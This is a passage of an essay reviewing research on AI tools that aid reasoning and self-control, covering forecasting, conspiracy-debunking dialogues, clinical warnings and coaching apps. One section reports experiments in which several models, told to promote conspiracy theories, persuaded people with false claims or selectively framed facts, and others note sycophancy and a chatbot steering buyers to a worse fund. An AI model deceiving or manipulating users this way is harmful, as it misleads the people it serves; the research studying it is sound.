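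Community Notes also comes up in a disagreement among supporters about whether agents deserve so much attention. A reader who broadly shared Douglas's aims called it probably the most successful recent tool of its kind, and it owes that success to a fairly simple algorithm. Sourbut likewise thinks that agents are only a narrow part of what software could do for human reasoning, and not especially appealing for many purposes. He would rather ask what software might help a particular group of people, and treat language models as one component. For example, a shared database that shows which claims rest on which evidence doesn't need an agent to act on anyone's behalf.

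Douglas agreed that much of the work will not involve language models. Agents have an advantage over databases because they can act, which matters most for people like the taxpayer. The case for agents is weaker for shared knowledge, and simpler software is easier to inspect. Douglas was also unsure that the "tech for thinking" approach would be enough if it only aided reasoning and coordination, and thought the best version might have to give people some direct influence and power.

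## AI advisers for beliefs and judgements

An AI adviser leaves the decision to the person it advises, so it can help only by changing what that person thinks. It can supply evidence they lack, argue against something they believe, or watch them work and warn them when they seem about to make a mistake. Of these, researchers have tested arguing against beliefs most thoroughly, mainly with people who believe conspiracy theories.

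Someone who comes away with a more accurate belief hasn't necessarily reasoned any better. She may just have accepted a better answer. One way to find out is to take the adviser away. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" that captures this:

skilling effect = (results without the aid, after using it until now) − (results without the aid, never having used it)

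Suppose doctors who have never used an AI adviser diagnose 70 cases in 100 correctly, and those using one diagnose 85. If the second group drops back to 70 when the adviser is switched off, it improved their answers but not their own skill. If they drop only to 78, they have learned something, and if they fall to 62, they have lost some skill. Few studies collect the data for this comparison. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt at all with how people's behaviour changes with continued use.

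Better answers are valuable, but a person who takes them on trust depends on the adviser being right, so it also matters whether the same method would persuade her of something false.

### Briefings and forecasts

Deep briefing, as Forethought calls it, is the most direct way to supply missing evidence. Suppose the director of a small theatre is deciding whether to move to a larger building. The system asks her what matters most to her and reads the emails and accounts she has given it access to. It looks up what happened to similar theatres that moved, works out who stands to gain or lose, and generates options she may have missed, such as sharing a building. It looks for weak points in each option and lists what is still unknown. Then it writes a short brief on the main trade-offs, with a confidence level for each point. If she doubts an assumption, such as that ticket sales will grow,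 she can change it and run the analysis again.

Deep briefing could help with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already thinks. A theatre director who is keen on a new building will ask about theatres that flourished after a move, but a brief that starts from every comparable theatre that moved will include the ones that closed. The benefit disappears if the system goes along with her enthusiasm, which language models have some tendency to do. A brief could also mislead her without containing a false sentence, by leaving out the theatres that closed. Forethought, which offers deep briefing as a design without experimental results, also worries that the important facts about a decision are often hard to put into words.

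On-demand forecasting is narrower and easier to score. Forethought imagines people asking about the future the way they now type a search query, and getting an answer as good as one from a superforecaster, someone with a consistently excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Suppose the director asks whether rents in her town will "go up a lot". The system first turns this into a question with a definite answer, such as whether the average commercial rent will be at least 10% higher in two years. It looks for a reference class, a set of similar past cases. If rents rose that much in 4 of the last 20 two-year periods, the starting estimate is 20%. It then searches for anything unusual about this case, finds plans for a new railway station, and raises the estimate to 30%. Finally, it explains the figure and warns her where the precise question may differ from what she meant.

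The reference class is meant to counter base-rate neglect. Going by the headlines alone, the director might have said 80%. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. If rents do not rise by 10%, her 80% scores 0.64 and the system's 30% scores 0.09. If they do, she scores 0.04 and the system scores 0.49. If the true chance is 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46, and the system's is 0.21.

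In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant makes people better forecasters. They had 991 participants answer six forecasting questions with an assistant's help. One group used a model told to follow superforecasters' methods. Another used the same kind of model, but told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. The first two groups' forecasts were 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group's.

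Both assistants probably helped by giving people useful facts, or a number closer to the truth than their own first guess. If people had instead been picking up sound methods, the assistant that neglected base rates should have done them little good or even some harm, yet it helped a lot. The quality of the advice may still have mattered somewhat. Without one unusual question that had a large influence on the results, the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one. Participants had the assistant throughout, so the experiment can't show whether they would have forecast better alone afterwards. It also doesn't show what a deceptive assistant could do, since the bad one's advice was careless rather than dishonest.

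The models in that experiment are now several generations old. By February 2026, Forethought judged the best AI forecasting systems comparable to strong human forecasters. An AI forecast is therefore more useful to the theatre director, who is not a strong forecaster, but she has less to add to it. If she overrules it, she may do worse than the AI alone. Forethought also notes that models' confidence is inconsistent and that they often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything in their training data. Some of the most important questions are of this kind, and past cases offer little guidance on them.

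### Arguing someone out of a conspiracy theory

People who believe a conspiracy theory have often read a lot about it. Many psychologists thought that arguing with them was close to useless because the theory met a need for certainty or belonging and believers would find a way around any counterevidence.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that counterevidence had failed to change people's minds because it was too general. If someone thinks the moon landing was faked because of how the flag moved, an argument about something else will not persuade them. The researchers asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised the theory in a sentence, and each participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The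 treatment group then spent about eight minutes in a three-round conversation with the model, which was given the participant's reasons and instructed to change their mind. The control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Both groups then rated the same sentence again.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the treated believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not faded when the researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months. It was smaller for people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but their belief still fell by almost 6 points.

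These are the figures as first published, but *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan reported in the publisher's notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging files had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers had told the journal about the problems themselves. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20% and persists at two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

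*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) is the best recent replication, and it comes from the original team. They repeated the dialogue with a newer model, GPT-5.2, as part of an experiment with 903 believers. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 in the treated group, and by 1.4 points in a control group that talked about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Among those who started above the midpoint, 23% of the treated group ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

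That is a large effect for a short conversation, but most of the participants still believed their theory at the end of it. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much weight they gave to the arguments. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

A belief of 80.5% corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1 in favour, and 65.9% to about 2 to 1. If we treat the averages as one person's beliefs, that person took the conversation as evidence that was about twice as likely if the theory was false as if it was true. That seems a modest update for someone who has just heard several good reasons to believe the moon landing was real.

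The dialogues also work, though less strongly, when little evidence is available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 people who held conspiratorial views in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The dialogue reduced belief by about 7 points more than an irrelevant chat in each experiment, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a static sheet of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and more on urging patience. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, has reported that short dialogues also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories in a preregistered experiment with 1,224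 people.

### Whether the facts do the persuading

The researchers think the facts the AI presents mostly explain these results, rather than its friendliness, its patience, or an undeserved reputation for neutrality. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,290 believers by removing one possible cause at a time.

The standard dialogue reduced belief by 10.9 points. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken the effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. An AI told to inform rather than persuade did about as well, although it did much less to build rapport. Replies half as long also worked. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and belief dropped by only 3.8 points.

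In the experiment with GPT-5.2, one group read a single message tailored to their own reasons instead of having a conversation. This had about 79% of the effect of the full dialogue. A tailored message is also simpler to build and easier to check than a chatbot.

Believing that the information comes from a machine doesn't seem necessary either. In a 2025 experiment, people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much. In PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, one of the researchers said that a person with the same knowledge could probably have done as well, but that hardly anyone can assemble so much information in real time. A professional fact-checker who examined claims from the 2024 dialogues rated 99.2% of them true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

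I find this account of what the AI did in these dialogues fairly convincing, though the comparisons were imprecise. In the experiment with 1,290 people, each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect of friendliness or length. The instruction to avoid evidence removed facts, sources and precision together, so their separate effects are unknown. People who trusted AI more moved further, although those with little trust still moved by about 11 points.

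### The same method with false claims

The defenders' reply is less reassuring because people also respond to inaccurate evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments they allowed the model to lie. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and classified about nine in ten as false.

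| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

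In the first experiment, participants started at about 55 on the scale. The earlier odds calculation gives a strength of about 1.8 for the case in favour of the theory and about 1.6 for the case against, so on average participants gave the two cases almost the same weight. They rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative, and saw both versions of the AI as about equally unbiased. A person can't check a dozen factual claims during a short conversation, and an invented figure looks much like a real one.

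The truth had some advantage. In that first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A correction straight after the conversation left belief lower than it had been at the start, although outside a laboratory the person who spreads a falsehood rarely arranges a correction. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion of participants who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, while the models that argued for a theory raised that proportion by at most 9 points. These were mock posts, but the difference was much larger than any in the belief ratings.

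Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds but hardly changed the effect of arguing against one. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up disputing the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which a check on each sentence would miss. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. So a company can build a model that resists this use, but the other three frontier models in the same experiment did not resist it.

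Research on political persuasion points the same way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to fill its case with facts and evidence was the most effective strategy on British political issues, but that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This supports the defenders' claim that evidence persuades. However, anything that looks like evidence can persuade, so its accuracy depends on the model and whoever instructs it.

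Chatbots that haven't been told to lie have a mixed record on misinformation. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested popular chatbots on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online, in some cases even after the charity had published a correction. Models are likely to be more reliable on claims that people have been debunking for decades, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, than on a picture that appeared this morning.

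These experiments give little reason to think that the participants became better reasoners. The most promising sign is that the 2024 dialogues also lowered belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, by about 3 points on average. But Costello and colleagues found that hearing a bad case for one conspiracy theory makes people more inclined to believe others, which should not happen if the drop came from better reasoning. More likely, any such conversation shifts a person's general sense of how common conspiracies are.

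The follow-ups to the assassination experiments are a better test, because participants had to judge a new event without the AI. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police arrested a gunman on his property, and Costello and colleagues asked earlier participants about it. Those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But among 872 people who returned after the Kirk experiment, the dialogue made no detectable difference to beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, though it slightly lowered their scores on conspiracy theories in general, by about 3 points. Participants therefore seem to have learned little, if anything, that they could use elsewhere.

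### Warnings in the background

People have to start a briefing or dialogue themselves, and they rarely ask for help with a mistake they haven't noticed. Forethought's "guardian angels" would flag actions their user might seriously regret, without being asked. In a clinic, such a program could catch anchoring and lapses of attention. An anchored doctor might settle on malaria in the first minute and give too little weight to a test result that suggests another disease.

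Serious mistakes are fairly rare, so the arithmetic of the medical test also applies to the program's warnings. Suppose 50 of a clinic's 1,000 decisions contain a serious mistake, and the program catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the sound decisions. It will raise 45 justified warnings and about 48 false alarms. After a few weeks, clinicians will start clicking the warnings away, which is known as alert fatigue. If the program flags only 1% of sound decisions, about five warnings in six are justified. Cutting false alarms can therefore matter more for a background checker than catching the last few mistakes.

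Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, ran into the same problem in practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda's older rule-based software could not handle the variety of cases its clinicians see. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a visit when the clinician requested it. Penda audited 100 cases internally and found some improvements in care, but it wanted the system to step in at key decisions without being asked or causing alert fatigue.

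The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern that the clinician may ignore, and red for a serious one that they must look at before going on. The clinician still decides what to do.

Penda and OpenAI compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, handled by clinicians with and without AI Consult. Physicians reviewed a sample of the records for errors. Clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI made the underlying model, so it had an interest in the result, though the reviewers were independent. This is probably the most useful evidence so far on background checking, because it comes from real patients and busy clinicians.

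As the study went on, clinicians with AI Consult set off red warnings less often. They may have become better at diagnosis, or just learned what to write in the record to avoid a warning. To tell these apart, Penda would have to switch the system off for some of them and compare their work with that of colleagues who never had it. The error rates also don't show what happens when a warning is wrong. A clinician with a full waiting room has little time to question it.

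The way an AI adviser delivers help may matter as much as the quality of that help. In a 2024 randomised trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference, although GPT-4 by itself scored well above both groups. The physicians using GPT-4 had to decide when to consult it and what to ask. Wang and Baiocchi point out more generally that a trial may be disappointing only because the tool delivers its help poorly.

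They also warn that a common trial design can give the wrong result. If researchers randomly switch an aid on and off from one patient to the next, experience with the aid may make doctors sharper or lazier even when it is off. The trial then doesn't show how aided doctors compare with doctors who have never used the aid.

### Anchoring, confirmation bias and base rates

Few experiments test an AI adviser against a named bias. The conspiracy dialogues come closest for confirmation bias, but they measure whether people changed their minds, and someone can drop a false belief while still looking only for evidence that suits them. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), an online experiment, American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found its answers depended mainly on their own characteristics. Those who already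 accepted the scientific consensus found the answers more credible, so giving people a chatbot does not remove the bias.

For anchoring, much of the existing research is about the opposite problem, in which the algorithm's recommendation becomes the anchor and people adjust too little from it. To try to avoid this, an adviser could ask for the person's own estimate before showing its own, though this would take some extra effort.

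The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues is relevant to base rates mainly because an assistant that neglected them still improved people's forecasts. The obvious trial would compare an AI adviser with the short course in natural frequencies that Gigerenzer describes, and test both groups some months later on problems that aren't presented as questions about probability.

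## AI aids for acting on one's own plans

A taxpayer who leaves her return until Friday gets little from a briefing or a debate, because she already believes she should start on Monday. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement weakness of will, or akrasia. According to Cosmos Institute's *The Last Temptation of Claude*, an essay on AI and self-control, someone is weak-willed only if she thinks another option is better, knows that she is falling short, and feels some struggle. Someone who calmly decides the return can wait isn't weak-willed, even if she is wrong.

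Procrastination is the everyday form of the problem, and *Behavior Change Support Systems for Self-Treating Procrastination* reports that it affects nearly one in five adults. The paper defines it as intentionally delaying something important despite knowing the consequences. The usual explanation is present bias, as in the tax example, but several earlier studies found no link between how steeply people discount later rewards and how much they procrastinate. *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* found a link when it tracked people's progress through a long real task, but not when it measured procrastination with a questionnaire or only by the day people finished. Discounting therefore probably explains part of procrastination, and an aid that targets it may do little for someone who delays because she doesn't know how to begin.

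### Points that bring the future forward

In 2019 Falk Lieder and three colleagues published a method for closing the gap between immediate reward and long-term value, which they called a cognitive prosthesis. It uses a program to assign points to each item on a to-do list.

The difficulty is deciding how many points each action should earn. Let *V* be the best total a person can still achieve from a given position onwards. The rule is

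added points = *V* after the action − *V* before it

(The full version multiplies the first term by a discount factor, to allow for the chance that everything ends early. Here it is 1.)

Suppose writing a report has a value of −3 now, because of the effort, and 10 later, while browsing the web has a value of 1 now and 0 later. Writing the report is the best plan, with a total value of −3 + 10 = 7, so *V* is 7 before either action.

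| Action | Reward now | *V* afterwards | Added points | Reward now plus points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the report | −3 | 10 | 10 − 7 = +3 | 0 |
| Browse | +1 | 0 | 0 − 7 = −7 | −6 |

Someone who looks only at the present prefers browsing (1) to the report (−3) without the points, but with them she prefers the report (0) to browsing (−6). The gap of 6 equals the difference between their long-run values, 7 for the report and 1 for browsing. Under this rule, the best action always scores 0, and any other action scores below 0 by the amount of long-run value she would lose by choosing it. Because 0 is a weak incentive, an app can add the same constant to every option without changing their order.

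The rule also stops people from gaming the points. If she splits the report into an outline and a draft, *V* rises from 7 to 8 and then to 10, so she earns 1 point and then 2, the same total of 3 as before. She also gains nothing by undoing a step and repeating it. A theorem from machine learning guarantees that awarding points this way never changes which overall plan is best. The guarantee doesn't cover a flat bonus for every step towards a goal with no deduction for steps away from it.

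This method assumes that people care about points. The taxpayer would start on Monday if losing a point felt as bad as an hour of paperwork, but may not mind losing points on a screen at all. Lieder's team ran four experiments to test whether the method works.

### The 2019 experiments

Two of the experiments used a game in which players flew an airplane between six cities, making a profit or a loss on each flight. People tend to miss the best route because it includes a large loss. In the first experiment, with 186 players, the median player without help lost 18.75 points a round. When the program included the added points in the profits and losses shown on screen, the median player gained 5 points by the original scoring. A cruder scheme, which added 50 points for every flight towards the most profitable city, didn't help and made a bad shortcut look attractive.

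The second experiment, with 316 players, displayed the points as stars. Median results rose from a loss of $0.73 a round to a gain of $0.17 when the stars showed the sum of the immediate reward and the added points. When players had to add the two themselves, the stars made no significant difference. This suggests that much of the benefit came from players not having to do the arithmetic.

The third is closer to ordinary procrastination. The researchers gave 111 online workers five tedious writing assignments, ten days, and a $20 bonus for finishing them all. With the calculated points, 85% finished, compared with 56% of those who had no points or the same number for every task. The psychologist Mike Oaksford, who was not involved, told Scientific American that the difference was "quite impressive". Nearly all of the difference came from getting started. The points raised the share of people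 who completed at least one assignment from 60% to 87%, and about 95% of them went on to finish all five, with or without the calculated points.

In the fourth experiment, the list had ten assignments. Five counted towards a $20 bonus, and the other five, which took just as much work, counted towards a $1 bonus. About 11% of people with the calculated points spent time on the $1 project, compared with 33% of people without points and 42% of people who simply got more points for longer tasks. But only 42% of people with the calculated points finished the $20 project, compared with 35% of people without points, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

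These are good results for such a simple display. But the hard part is deciding what each project is worth, and the researchers already knew that because they had set the bonuses. On a real to-do list, someone has to put a value on learning Portuguese or phoning an aunt, and the quality of the points depends on how sensible those values are.

The calculation is also difficult, because the program has to consider every combination of finished and unfinished tasks, which means 32 for five tasks and more than a billion for thirty. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2020) presents a method that can handle lists of realistic size. In a worked example from *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (2021), once the user has finished the tasks for her main goal, slacking off earns about 10 points and the best task for a minor goal earns 7. So the method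 doesn't necessarily push people to work more, provided that someone has specified the value of rest.

*Gamification of Behavior Change* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the principle to habits, with a chatbot that encouraged people to drink water before meals. Its model rates the strength of a habit from 0 to 1, and each success earns points in proportion to how far the habit is from full strength. If the maximum is 13, a complete beginner earns 13 points for a glass of water and someone at 0.8 earns 3, so the reward shrinks as the habit grows. During a 40-day experiment, people who received points reported drinking water before meals 14.7 times on average, compared with 11.6 in each of two groups without points. The points worked as a prosthetic while people received them, but afterwards the groups did not detectably differ in how often they drank the water or how habitual it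 felt.

### Coaches that talk

Unlike a points system, a language model can ask people what they are trying to achieve. Most recent trials study this. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026), employed adults set three career goals for the month. One group first talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a coach running on Claude Sonnet. Another answered written questions on the same topics, and a control group just typed in its goals.

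Two weeks later, the Leon group rated its progress at 3.45 on a seven-point scale and the control group at 3.02, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. The group given written questions rated its progress at 3.34, which is not significantly different from the Leon group. These figures cover 323 of the 517 people who started. The rest failed attention checks or didn't return, in similar numbers across the groups. People felt more accountable to Leon than to a form, and those who felt accountable tended to report more progress. That may matter over months, as people forget a questionnaire, but a two-week trial can't show it. For now, good written questions seem to provide most of the benefit at almost none of the cost.

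Who writes the goals matters a good deal. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 543 people, found that guidance from a chatbot helped people set goals and that feedback added the most. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested goals written by a model. All 470 participants wrote a reflection on their past year. Half then wrote three goals themselves, and the other half had to retype, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflections.

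The model's goals scored much higher on the usual checklist (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant, time-bound), at 4.7 out of 5 against 3.7 for the goals people wrote themselves. But of the 332 people who came back after two weeks, 73% of those with their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47% of those with the model's. People also remembered the model's goals less accurately. They felt less ownership of them too, especially if they had little confidence in their own abilities, and such people may be the most likely to ask for help.

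Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to authorship, and they may be right, but the model may also have inferred the wrong goals. It was given little more than a hundred words from some participants, and participants agreed much less that its goals reflected what they truly wanted. They also couldn't edit the three goals, a restriction few real users would accept. Letting participants correct the drafts would help to separate the two explanations.

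Exercise is a useful test of these aids because wearable devices can measure it. *Bloom* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 54 people that compared a fitness app with a language-model coach to the same kind of app without one. As Stanford HAI describes it, the coach asks about the user's goals and proposes adjustable weekly plans. People with the coach enjoyed exercise more, were kinder to themselves about missed goals, and spent over five times as long in the app. The wearable data showed no clear advantage for them. The trial was small enough to have missed a modest effect, but the result is a reason not to judge these tools by how users feel about them.

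In the largest trial, *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewer talked to 2,719 people who spent about three hours a day on social media. In one version, the interviewer drew out people's own reasons for cutting down and steered away from reasons not to. In another, it explored both sides evenly, and in a third, it told people to cut down and advised them how. A control group talked about how they spent their time.

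Drawing out people's own reasons raised motivation most, by 0.52 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 for direct advice and 0.21 for the even-handed conversation. Two weeks later, the effects of drawing out reasons and direct advice had shrunk to about 0.15. But direct advice reduced reported social media use most, by 24 minutes a day relative to the control group. The other two groups reported 11 or 12 minutes less than the control group, which is only weak evidence of a real change. Chopra and colleagues suggest that direct advice did better because it left people with concrete tactics, such as installing an app blocker. That fits weakness of will, since these people mostly needed a way to act on a wish they already had.

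### Help with money

Spending is an obvious use for such aids, but research so far has mostly examined what people believe and choose in experiments. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, found in three studies that a model designed to correct a financial misconception could do so durably, while one told only to discuss it did no better than people reflecting alone and sometimes entrenched the mistake. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, in *AI Financial Advice*, had a representative sample of adults write their own requests for spending and investing advice, then simulated lifetimes in which people followed the answers. Because the simulation assumes that people follow the advice, it can assess the advice's quality but not whether weakness of will would stop people from acting on it. A registered trial, *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education*,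 should be more informative, because it will track consenting students' debts and missed payments through credit-bureau records.

Sellers can use the same technology. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the effect. Wendy De La Rosa, speaking to Knowledge at Wharton, worries that shopping with AI will also dull the "pain of payment", the discomfort that makes people think before they spend. Someone with one assistant that reminds her of her budget may face hundreds of companies using their own assistants to get her to ignore it.

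### Reflection scaffolding and guardian angels

Forethought describes a more ambitious aid called "reflection scaffolding", a coach for people who aren't sure what they want. Suppose a nurse is wondering whether to take a job in another city. The system lets her do most of the talking, keeps a private picture of her concerns, and occasionally asks a question or points out a contradiction. It tries to help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want. It might then suggest an experiment, such as spending a working week in the new city, and check in with her afterwards. It should also recognise a mental health crisis and refer her to an expert.

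Guardian angels, the programs that might catch a doctor's mistake, could also help people avoid acting on impulse. Suppose a manager is writing a furious reply to a colleague at eleven at night, with the whole department copied in. The program checks the draft, the recipients and signs of tiredness or hurry. Depending on how serious the problem seems, it does nothing or shows a small visual cue, a question or an explicit warning. It might offer to hold the message until morning or suggest a calmer version, but she can still send the original. If she has agreed beforehand, it could also alert someone she trusts.

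In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant they built that asks computer users what they intend to do, clarifies the answer with a question or two, and then checks the screen every two seconds. It can tell a lecture from a cat video on YouTube, whereas an ordinary blocker can only ban the whole site, and it sends a polite notification when the user drifts off task.

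Twenty-two people used the assistant for a week, a plain reminder of their intention for another week, and a program that only logged their activity for a third. They were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder, a difference of about three minutes in an average session. A language model classified activity as off task in much the same way for this measure as it did for deciding when to interrupt, so the improvement may partly reflect people learning which screens counted as on task. People's own ratings of how well they kept to their intentions also rose, from 4.23 to 4.44 out of 5. They found the assistant more disruptive than either alternative. About half raised privacy concerns, and one switched it off whenever payments came up.

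### Whose preference counts

An aid of this kind has to favour one of the user's own conflicting wishes over another. On Sunday the taxpayer wanted to start her taxes the next day, but on Monday evening she wants to watch television. Forethought favours the choice she will endorse later. The usual defence is that she favours that choice herself. According to Cosmos Institute, a weak-willed person identifies with her judgement and regards the impulse as foreign, which is why she regrets giving in.

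Sometimes, though, following the impulse is better than sticking to the plan. In an experiment at Stanford, young children could eat one marshmallow at once or wait and get two. Those who waited seemed to do better in later life, but a larger study in 2018 found only a mild correlation after accounting for family background. Cosmos Institute suggests that a child from a home where adults break their promises has good reason not to wait. If she thinks she has a 40% chance of getting two marshmallows and a 60% chance of getting none, she can expect 0.8 of a marshmallow on average by waiting, which is less than the one she can eat now. A program that gave her points for patience would be using the wrong *V*. Likewise, a man who has put off his law school application for three years may be finding out that he doesn't want to be a lawyer.

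The same question is more pressing in the social media trial, where the conversation that took both sides of people's feelings seriously raised their motivation least. A one-sided coach seems fine for someone who has asked for help cutting down. But the participants were simply people with Instagram or TikTok on their phones, and the coach may have given some of them the wish to cut down, rather than helping them act on a wish they already had. Forethought calls tools that manipulate or constrain people's choices "fallen angels", and a well-meant aid could become one.

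A sensible compromise would let the user set the plan in advance and override it easily, and would ask her some days later whether she was glad she overrode it. If a friend in distress messages her during a session marked "finish report", the intention she typed at nine o'clock is a poor guide to what she should do. If she keeps ignoring the warnings and keeps being glad she did, the plan probably needs changing.

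### The objection from character

An aid that supports the right preference may still do the person no lasting good. Cosmos Institute refers to the Desert Fathers, fourth-century Christian monks who thought that people strengthen the will by struggling against temptation. On this view, a woman who spends less time on social media because a program keeps interrupting her has not gained any self-control.

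People have long arranged for outside help in sticking to their plans. They put the alarm clock across the room, sign contracts with penalties, and ask a friend to meet them at the gym. In the social media trial, people in the control group would pay $3.00 on average for the premium version of an app blocker, and drawing out participants' own reasons for cutting down raised that by $0.82. People don't generally think less of someone for using such aids, and knowing one's own weaknesses well enough to plan around them is arguably part of good character.

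This reply is convincing for an aid that holds people to a decision they have already made, but it is a weaker answer to the essay's main worry, which is about AI that makes the decision for them. The essay calls this a "meta-temptation". A smoker who lights up while thinking "I shouldn't" at least sees what she is doing, whereas someone who lets a model decide what she thinks, telling herself she will review it, has handed over the deliberation that might have shown her this was an excuse. The experiment with AI-written goals gives this worry some support, since people acted less on goals they had no part in writing.

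There is less evidence that these aids weaken people's will. When the water-drinking points stopped, people did about as well as those who had never had them, and some users of the screen-watching assistant said they were less easily distracted even when away from the computer. But both studies lasted only weeks, and drinking water takes little self-control. Losing the ability to manage without an aid also matters more to some people than to others. The taxpayer wants her return filed and may be happy to need the same help next year, while someone trying to stay away from gambling sites has more reason to care what happens when her phone is dead.

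## Errors in the aid, over-reliance and loss of skill

A dead phone is an obvious failure, but an aid that runs and gives wrong output is harder to deal with. Its user has to notice the error, and she probably took up the aid because she does that kind of thinking unreliably. Over-reliance means following an AI system's output when it is wrong and the user could have known. Ignoring the system when it is right also does harm, and a simple model shows how the two mistakes add up.

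### How a pair can do worse than the AI alone

A person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, with these results:

| Who is right | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 |
| Only the person | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

By itself, the AI gets 80 right and the person gets 70. Now she sees the AI's answer to each question before she gives her final one. If they agree, she has no reason to change anything, and with only two possible answers they agree when both are wrong as well as when both are right. Her choices therefore matter only in the 30 disagreements. Let *a* be how often she follows the AI when only it is right, and *b* how often she follows it when only she is right. Her final score is

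60 + 20*a* + 10(1 − *b*)

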